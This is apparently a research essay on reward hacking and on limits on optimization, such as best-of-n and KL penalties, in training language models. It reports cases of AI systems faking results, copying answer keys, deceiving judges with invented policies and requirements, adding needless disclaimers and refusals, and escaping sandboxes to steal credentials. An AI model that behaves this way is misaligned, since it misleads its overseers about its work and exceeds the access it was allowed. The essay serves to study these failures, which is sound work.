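Best-of-n has no training run to stop, so the developer limits optimization by choosing n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the n with the highest average true reward. It first requires a one-time calibration on a sample of replies with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

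HedgeTune then converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and looks for the n at which

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, from u = 0 to u = 1

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 10, for example, a further increase makes replies in roughly the top 9.5% more likely and all others less likely. The average true reward peaks when the gain from the first group exactly cancels the loss from the second.

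The curve of average true reward against the number of candidates, n, can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose replies between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking have a true reward of 1, as do the top 0.1%, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is then 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 30 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. A developer should therefore calculate the whole curve from the calibration sample instead of accepting the first turning point.

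The calibration sample also limits how large an n the developer can justify. At n = 100, roughly the top 1% of replies become more likely, and a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. At n = 1,000, the choice of n would depend on a single reply.

The developer can also weaken the selection by using soft best-of-n, which draws n candidate replies and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). If λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 10 and three candidates scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it picks them about 72%, 27% and 1% of the time.

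Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates around a chosen average and keeps the best. Khalaf and colleagues showed that, when proxy scores are spread evenly, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible tradeoff between proxy reward and KL. It has one setting to tune, while soft best-of-n has two.

In one test, the researchers built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top 5% of replies, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model, some of them on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, they could reach its peak by adjusting n or λ. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best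 setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

If the developer recalibrates after every improvement in the proxy, the system returns to the peak each time and never gains a safety margin. With soft best-of-n, the developer can instead hold n fixed and adjust only λ. As with ordinary best-of-n, no reply can then become more than n times as likely as under the reference policy, even if the calibration is wrong and λ is much too high.

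## The case for leaving a margin, and the objections

A developer who can limit optimization still needs a reason to do so once the reward has improved. The strongest theoretical reason for any limit comes from Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

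### How much information a safe reward needs

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer chooses a proxy reward that scores outcomes. An outcome is everything the system will observe, such as all the requests, data and test results that a coding agent ever receives. The proxy is what they call a consequentialist objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the system brings the outcome about. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and does whatever gives the highest expected proxy reward.

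They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One runs on an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward function, so it rearranges the world into something nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold chosen between these two outcomes, and therefore worse than acting at random.

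Their practical example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could patch either fault after finding it, but there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

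The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, and D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

A toy case explains the multiplication. Say one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Only one outcome in a million will turn out to be attainable. We can picture this as sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and then drawing one group to be the attainable one. The system takes whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward, so the proxy needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. In each group, raising the chance of this from 0.1% to 90% takes at least

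D = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

and a million groups need at least 8.5 million bits.

If each comparison records only which reply won, a developer with 1.4 million comparisons, about as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, gets at most 1.4 million bits of information. By the same formula, a system that fully optimized the resulting proxy would reach a safe outcome at most 22% of the time. Doubling the data raises this limit to 38%. If random behavior is safe 95% of the time, full optimization is still far less safe than random behavior, even with the much better reward.

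A language model also learns about human preferences from its pretraining text, so a real developer starts with more information than the comparisons provide. But Marklund and colleagues expect that a real developer would also need much more information. Describing one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

### What the theorem leaves out

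The assumption that outcomes have independent rewards is very strong, because reward models are useful only if judgments about some replies carry over to others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share the same true reward. The result then depends on the chance that the system can reach a cluster. They argue that clustering may not help, because similar outcomes may be reachable only together. If so, the toy case would still require 8.5 million bits.

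The opposite assumption is that each outcome in a cluster is attainable independently of the rest. If each cluster contains a million outcomes, the system can then reach a given cluster 63% of the time, and the lower bound falls to about 13 bits, which rules out almost nothing. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, and how much the theorem should worry someone depends on how well they think human judgments generalize to the situations a capable system could create.

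The theorem also applies only when the designer fixes the reward once and the system maximizes it with full knowledge of its environment. Developers usually stop training today's language models early and then run them with frozen parameters, and the models don't explicitly maximize anything. Some researchers worry that such models may still behave as if they pursued an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen models are safe.

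Goldilocks' Law, mentioned earlier alongside quantilizers, is more encouraging. In its setup, a KL penalty keeps the system close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and a number λ sets the optimization pressure. However little information the designer can supply, optimizing some proxy at some λ above zero does better on average than those starting policies.

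The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first grows at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. If some of those policies are better than others, this rate is positive, so a little optimization pressure increases the average true reward.

The error in this proxy is mild because its noise is unrelated to how good an outcome is. A reward model that rewards broken links has a worse kind of error, and optimizing it might do harm from the start. The proof also shows that a useful λ exists, but not how to find it. With a better proxy, meaning a larger η, outcomes improve faster at first, but the proof doesn't establish where the improvement ends. So Goldilocks' Law supports some limited optimization, but a developer can't use it to decide whether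 to keep the old limit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should leave a safety margin because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers could stop optimization early or restrict the model's capacity. The paper draws on results similar to the earlier ones about heavy-tailed errors. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true rewards, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in every direction that the proxy doesn't measure.

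This may well be right for future agents that can act in many ways, but current reward models look less dangerous under moderate optimization. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy-tailed errors in the two they tested, and Gui and colleagues found that high-scoring answers were usually at least as good as average ones. Not knowing the breaking point also makes any particular limit hard to defend, because the old limit might already be past it.

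### Reasons to hold the old limit

The developer has evidence about how the system behaves near the old limit. Suppose people check 3,000 replies from the reference policy and find nothing dangerous. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 is dangerous. Best-of-10 sampling makes no reply more than ten times as likely, whichever reward model picks the reply, so they can be equally confident that the rate after selection is below about one in 100. With best-of-100, that bound rises to about one in 10, and with best-of-1,000 the check no longer provides a useful bound.

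Tests of the old optimized system are less useful, because a new reward model picks different candidates from the same ten. A developer who holds n at 10 keeps the guarantee but still has to test the new system.

The developer could also raise n to 100 and run the same tests there, which would work well for common failures but less well for rare ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that oversight good enough to prevent harm in the average case may not prevent rare failures, particularly in situations unlike those in training. A lower n at least limits how much selection can raise the frequency of a failure that the tests miss.

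Better accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't prove that a reward model is safer, because the whole improvement could come from comparisons between ordinary replies of similar quality, with every dangerous misjudgment still in place.

Overshooting can also lose much more than holding the limit gives up. In the earlier best-of-n example, holding the limit gave up only about 4% of the possible reward, and a developer who cared only about average reward needed to be 56% sure of the improvement before raising the limit. That calculation assumed overshooting would reduce reward by just 0.06 units. If overshooting would instead eliminate the system's entire benefit of 1.00, the developer should be at least 95% sure. The required confidence could be higher still for irreversible harm.

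### Lost usefulness and arbitrary limits

The 4% is still a loss to users. A medical assistant that optimizes less may miss a diagnosis, and the developer's caution does not help that patient. Shah and colleagues note that less exploration during training can keep a system from finding ways to hack its reward, but also from finding creative solutions that people would want.

In the earlier example of a rare disaster, raising the limit gained 0.05 units per reply, where one unit is a standard deviation in the quality of ordinary replies, but made one reply in a million harmful. Leaving the limit alone is therefore better on average only if each harmful reply does more than 50,000 units of harm. A rude answer does far less harm than that, but help with a biological weapon may do more.

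*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that even a simple industrial controller performs worse on average when engineers design it to withstand the worst disturbances. Giving up performance for more assurance may be appropriate in sensitive settings, but researchers don't yet understand these trade-offs well for language models.

The developer may also have chosen the old limit arbitrarily, because the computing budget ran out or because it was the default in a training script. In the best-of-n example, let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and suppose the developer had stopped at d = 3, past the old peak at d = 2. The better reward model moves the peak to d = 2.5, so a limit of 3 is still too high. Lowering it to 2.5 would give more reward and less risk.

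### When a better reward makes harder optimization safe

A sufficiently good reward might remove the need for a tight limit on optimization. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple example for testing this. The true value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and the proxy measures only happiness. The world starts with 3 units of each, for a true value of 6. At first, happiness can rise without reducing beauty. Once the sum reaches 20, every further gain in happiness takes resources away from beauty.

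The table adds two better proxies, which give beauty some of its proper weight. The first row assumes the optimizer leaves beauty alone for as long as it can.

| What the developer does | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes happiness, stops before beauty falls | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Optimizes happiness fully | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| Gives beauty a tenth of its weight, optimizes fully | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
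| Gives beauty half its weight, optimizes fully | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| Optimizes true value fully | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

If the proxy gives beauty half its proper weight, fully optimizing it leaves the world better than it started. At a tenth of the proper weight, the world ends up worse than it started, even though this proxy also improves on the original. Measuring happiness more precisely wouldn't help at all. So a developer needs to know whether the new reward includes something important that the old one missed.

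Stopping early with the crude proxy is better than fully optimizing the half-weight one, but only if the developer can tell when beauty is about to fall. A developer whose system is still poor also has less to lose from full optimization. A world with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for example, would improve from 4 to 4.25 even if happiness were fully optimized.

### Moving the trade-off instead

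Developers might do better to look for methods that are both safe and capable. Shah and colleagues recommend expanding the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be made safer without performing worse, or vice versa. Usually this means reducing how much performance a safe design loses. They also advise measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use.

They don't expect quantilizers to be worth their drawbacks, because quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, including plans that aren't dangerous. They haven't measured this, and most of the alternatives they discuss are also untested in frontier systems. Their judgment is also about whether to adopt quantilizers in the first place. A developer who already limits optimization would forgo only the benefit of loosening that limit, and that benefit may be small.

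Training over a short horizon is the exception that has had some testing. If a coding agent writes its own tests and is rewarded for passing them, it can learn to write easy tests. In short-horizon training, an overseer rewards tests that look useful, and the agent gets no credit for what happens after the test-writing step. The overseer doesn't have to notice the exploit, because easy tests don't look especially useful. Shah and colleagues report that this prevented such reward hacking in language-model agents, though short horizons can make an agent worse at long-term planning.

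*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) challenges KL limits more directly. Its method, PET, retrains an ordinary reward model to correct its mistakes. The current reward model selects the best of several replies, typically 64, and the retraining lowers the scores of the selected replies relative to replies from a reference policy. The reward model must also still predict the human comparisons, which prevents the retraining from lowering the scores of replies that the comparisons clearly support.

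Xu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter AI judge compared its summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Distance from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

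They conclude that a pessimistic reward makes KL limits unnecessary. The experiment shows that a model can move very far from its reference policy without getting worse on average. But the model without a KL limit beat the ordinary one with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, and an average win rate on summaries can't rule out rare severe errors. Earlier tests of the reference policy would be very weak evidence about a model that has moved 114 nats away from it.

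Their best-of-n results give more support to holding optimization fixed. The pessimistic reward model won 38.2% of comparisons with 16 candidates and 36.8% with 128, while the ordinary model rose from 28.4% to 34.2% over the same range. A developer who switched to the pessimistic model and stayed at 16 candidates would have gained more than one who kept the ordinary model and used 128.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, their method does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, which someone worried about missing features would reject.

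Pessimism also depends on knowing where the reward model is uncertain. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a model that gives each reply a single score has no principled measure of this. They propose predicting a range of possible scores and replacing them with

−β · log(average of e^(−score/β))

where β is the KL penalty coefficient. With β = 1, a reply that certainly deserves 1 keeps that score, but one equally likely to deserve 3 or −1 gets about −0.3. If better data narrows the second reply's possibilities to 2 and 0, its score rises to about 0.6, although the average is still 1. The formula thus relaxes the developer's caution automatically as the reward model becomes more certain, which is helpful only if the certainty is justified.

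Other ways of moving the trade-off may also work better for some reward models than for others. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization did slightly worse than reference resets with their strongest reward model, which was harder to hack.

Online learning doesn't assume a fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer could correct the system as it acts, and that the system could request feedback on uncertain outcomes or learn what people want from its surroundings. They don't prove that this prevents catastrophe. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds of new comparisons but never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization. Restarting also keeps optimization pressure from building up across rounds, so a developer can combine new feedback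 with a fixed limit on optimization.

### Choosing the size of the margin

To set a margin, the developer needs to estimate where the proxy fails and how wrong that estimate could be. In the best-of-n example, the new peak is at 6.25 nats and the developer holds at 4. If the error in the estimated peak is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nat, there is about a 1% chance that the true peak is below 4. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, the chance rises to about 13%.

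The developer also needs to know how bad the failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon someone would notice it. Neth describes a strategy called "chill optimization", in which the developer stops optimizing when true value starts to fall, builds a better proxy, and repeats the process. This doesn't require an exact measurement of true value, but the developer must notice the fall and work out whether optimization caused it. If harm takes a month to appear and the developer raises the limit every week, the system will be about four steps past the failure point before the first warning. Slow feedback therefore requires a wider margin or less frequent increases.

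Finally, the developer needs evidence about the errors that selection would find. The company in the first example hoped that its new reward model had reduced the share of replies wrongly given the top score from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. To be 95% confident of this, it would have to draw about 30,000 replies and find no such error, though people would need to read only the replies that got the top score. They could still miss errors they don't know how to recognize, so even finding none wouldn't justify using up the whole margin.

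## What developers did when their rewards improved

Developers seldom publish how hard they optimize each of their rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so for its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the number of training steps for a rule-based reward and a learned one, and some of the reasons the numbers differ.

### DeepSeek's two rewards

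DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have required extra computing power and complicated the process.

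The run lasted 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over the run. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. The largest coefficient that failed to prevent hacking in the judge experiment by Liu and colleagues was 100 times as large. DeepSeek also reset the reference policy every 400 steps, which in theory weakens the penalty further, and nothing limited the total distance from the base model. The company explained that a model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stable training. It also preferred an algorithm without a per-token KL penalty, because such a penalty may discourage long answers. These reasons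 concern stability and capability, and DeepSeek didn't present the penalty as a safety measure.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which its reward rules didn't penalize. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing grew steadily worse without this reward but not with it. Coding performance fell slightly with the reward, but DeepSeek kept it because it better reflected people's preference for readable reasoning.

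R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, where no rule can check the answer. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the order of the replies randomized, and DeepSeek discarded the pairs with similar scores. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected replies comparable in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't favor long ones. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled safe or unsafe.

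Despite these precautions, the model could hack the helpfulness reward. In one case DeepSeek shows, this reward kept rising during training while the model got worse at programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

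The second stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbot replies, from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek credits this stage mainly with improving instruction-following and appeal to users. But DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons made with Arena-Hard's own judging prompt. The test therefore probably shares some of the reward's faults, which makes the gain weaker evidence of better conversation than it looks.

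DeepSeek limited optimization of a flawed reward to 400 steps because of reward hacking. There is no sign that it wanted a safety margin beyond that, and it didn't publish the step at which performance began to fall, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit was to that point. It described large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge and hoped that a robust reward model would solve this. This suggests that DeepSeek would use a better reward model to train for longer.

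Evaluation time also limited optimization. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because they take a long time to evaluate. It planned to make the evaluations more efficient in its next version and expected more training to improve results.

### Dropping the KL penalty

In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, an open recipe for training reasoning models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with no KL penalty, and it reached 50% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many steps.

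The researchers explained that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it too far from the initial model. A model that learns long chains of thought "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so they considered the restriction unnecessary. They didn't argue that a verifiable reward is safe to optimize without a limit. They explained separately that they had chosen a rule-based reward because learned reward models usually suffer from reward hacking.

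The researchers also made the reward more accurate. Mathematical answers come in many forms, and a program that compares them can make mistakes, so a language model rewrote questions to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c.

*DAPO* loosened a second restraint. The standard algorithm stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20% in an update, and the researchers raised this limit to 28% so that rare tokens could become common faster. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% before the cutoff, instead of 1.2%. The researchers combined a cleaner reward with looser limits, but they didn't present the cleaner reward as a reason to loosen the limits.

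They also did not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty. They attribute the rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes, including the looser cutoff, which added two percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues' comparison on grade-school mathematics is better evidence that a KL penalty does little for rule-based rewards.

Removing the KL penalty doesn't always work. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without the penalty, but a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's, was enough to prevent this. The researchers suggest the cause may be specific to spatial questions.

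The motive here was also stability. Reward hacking was a separate problem, and Liao and colleagues tried to fix it by changing the reward. In one version of the training, the model had to describe what it saw before answering, but it sometimes skipped the description and still met the formatting rules. The researchers added a reward for length, and the model then added extra empty tags to some answers, which earned the reward. A developer who had increased optimization as soon as the length reward was in place would have been relying on a fix that didn't work.

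### A stronger judge and a stronger exploit

For writing and conversation, a developer might improve the reward by using an AI judge that reasons before scoring. Liu and colleagues compared such judges with ones that score directly. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the written reasoning of the 120-billion-parameter gold judge and then practiced predicting its scores. The researchers used each judge to train smaller language models for up to 1,200 steps.

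Most models trained with direct judges of up to 14 billion parameters eventually got the top score from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger direct judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and didn't fall.

When the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. Asked for an essay on habits to change in order to become successful, one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, refused and cited a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a policy forbidding this kind of essay. The researchers found the same strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the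 gold judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two replies side by side. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to invent requirements that its own reply satisfied and add them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and preferred the reply that met them.

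The judges' accuracy beforehand predicted these results poorly. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of replies, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking, as with other direct judges |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as with direct judges |
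| 4B, reasoning, with the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to ordinary reward hacking, while the judge with the lowest agreement did not. In the last two rows, a rising gold score didn't mean better replies either.

A developer who switched to a reasoning judge but still trained for only a few hundred steps would have stopped before the rapid rise, and probably before the deceptive strategy took over. Training for 1,100 steps because both scores were rising could have produced a model that refuses to write essays, and checking with GPT-4.1 might not have helped. This is unusually direct support for keeping a limit on training after improving the judge, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that. The slow early rise also suggests that stopping then would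 have gained only part of what a better judge might offer.

### Reward hacking in trained agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether 13 models would take illegitimate shortcuts in realistic tasks that they could complete honestly. The models could run commands and edit files, and a program logged what they did. In one task, the model had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning system. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the trained system, and submitted an empty file with made-up results. In another task, OpenAI's o3 copied the correct answers from a file that the instructions didn't mention.

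| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and a base model. DeepSeek trained V3 for conversation mainly on written examples, but trained R1-Zero with long reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. The sample sizes imply about 275 scored attempts per model, so V3 used an exploit in about two attempts and R1-Zero in about 38.

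Thaman cautions that the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had no written examples to learn from and no preference training, either of which might have discouraged cheating. In each of the other three companies' product lines, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates. These comparisons are even less controlled, because the models also differ in ability and training data.

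The harder versions of the tasks took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on them, including the two Claude models that had no exploits on the standard versions. A developer who tests a system on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often it will cheat on difficult ones.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to exploit, for example by restricting access to the grading files and checking submissions more strictly. These changes cut the exploit rate across all the models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But the models had already finished training, so they couldn't learn to exploit the stricter checks. Thaman expects such repairs to help less as models find subtler exploits. The result strongly supports improving rewards, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely optimize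 harder afterwards.

### Repairs and pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic has described how it repaired rewards while training a large model, Claude Mythos Preview. For the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and safety published in April 2026, Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. The model tried to get around network restrictions to download data and shortcut its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. At these rates, a run with as many answers as R1-Zero's would include about 2,700 attempts and 530 successes.

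Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of this model's training in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the training environments (the tasks and their rewards), and resumed training.

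By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments used for its production models for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacks and impossible tasks, and returned them to use only after repairs. Some bad environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The freeze was a form of quality control that limited changes to the environments, not the amount of training.

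Some of the faults were errors in the training software. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, and the error also affected two earlier models. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

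A clearer case of limiting optimization for safety came that summer. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect attempts to escape or probe them. It then resumed most of the training but kept some environments paused until people could review them or an updated monitor was ready.

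Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what such flaws can do by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks in the same simulations.

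The researchers deliberately used bad environments, so the experiment shows what Anthropic's repairs are meant to prevent but shows little about how much training good environments can support. The model seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving, so a developer who optimized harder and then ran only such tests might miss the damage. Qi and colleagues also expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve.

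Anthropic has another defense, which limits the harm that reward hacking does to a model's wider behavior without limiting how hard the company optimizes. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes experiments in which researchers told models during training that hacking was allowed. The models then showed much less deception and sabotage elsewhere, possibly because they no longer associated hacking with breaking the rules. Anthropic uses this technique as a backstop in case it misses some hacks.

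### Whether anyone held a limit

No developer is publicly known to have improved a reward and then kept optimization at its old level for safety reasons. Anthropic's summer pause had a safety motive, but the company resumed most of the training once it had better monitoring. DeepSeek's 400-step limit lasted throughout R1's training, but it applied to a reward the company still considered unreliable.

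Researchers who develop better rewards tend to see them as a way to loosen limits on optimization. OpenAI's researchers hoped that better reward models would let them optimize well beyond 10 nats of KL divergence, and Xu and colleagues presented their pessimistic reward model, PET, as a reason to drop KL limits.

A developer may still have held a limit without announcing it. To tell, outsiders would need to know how far two successive models had moved from their starting points, how much the reward had improved between them, and why the developer had stopped where it did. DeepSeek published step counts but no KL distances, and Anthropic published its reasons for pausing but neither figure. A limit could also stay the same by accident. That would reduce risk just as well for a while, but the developer would have no safety reason to keep it once more computing power became available.

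## Why a developer may spend a safety gain even without rivals

Even without competitors, a developer might use a better reward to get more capability. If a safety improvement makes extra capability less dangerous, the developer can reasonably want more capability. This effect is called risk compensation, and economists have argued about its size for fifty years, mostly using evidence from cars.

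### Cars, seat belts and stock-car racing

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windshields that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more aggressively because they felt less likely to die in a crash.

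The study soon drew criticism. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed its equations, found them unstable and objected that Peltzman had omitted important factors. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the work "primitive" and said he would have told an undergraduate who submitted it to start again. He still defended the basic theory and thought the remaining disagreement was about the size of the response in particular cases.

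Seat belt laws offer a better test, because a belt can't directly protect a pedestrian or cyclist. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. New York passed the first US law in 1984, and nearly every other state followed at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from every state for 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison of belt use and deaths, so they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced. More belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them.

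They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's figure was 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of that gap, but so could differences between drivers, since cautious people are more likely to obey a new belt law and may have had less to gain from it.

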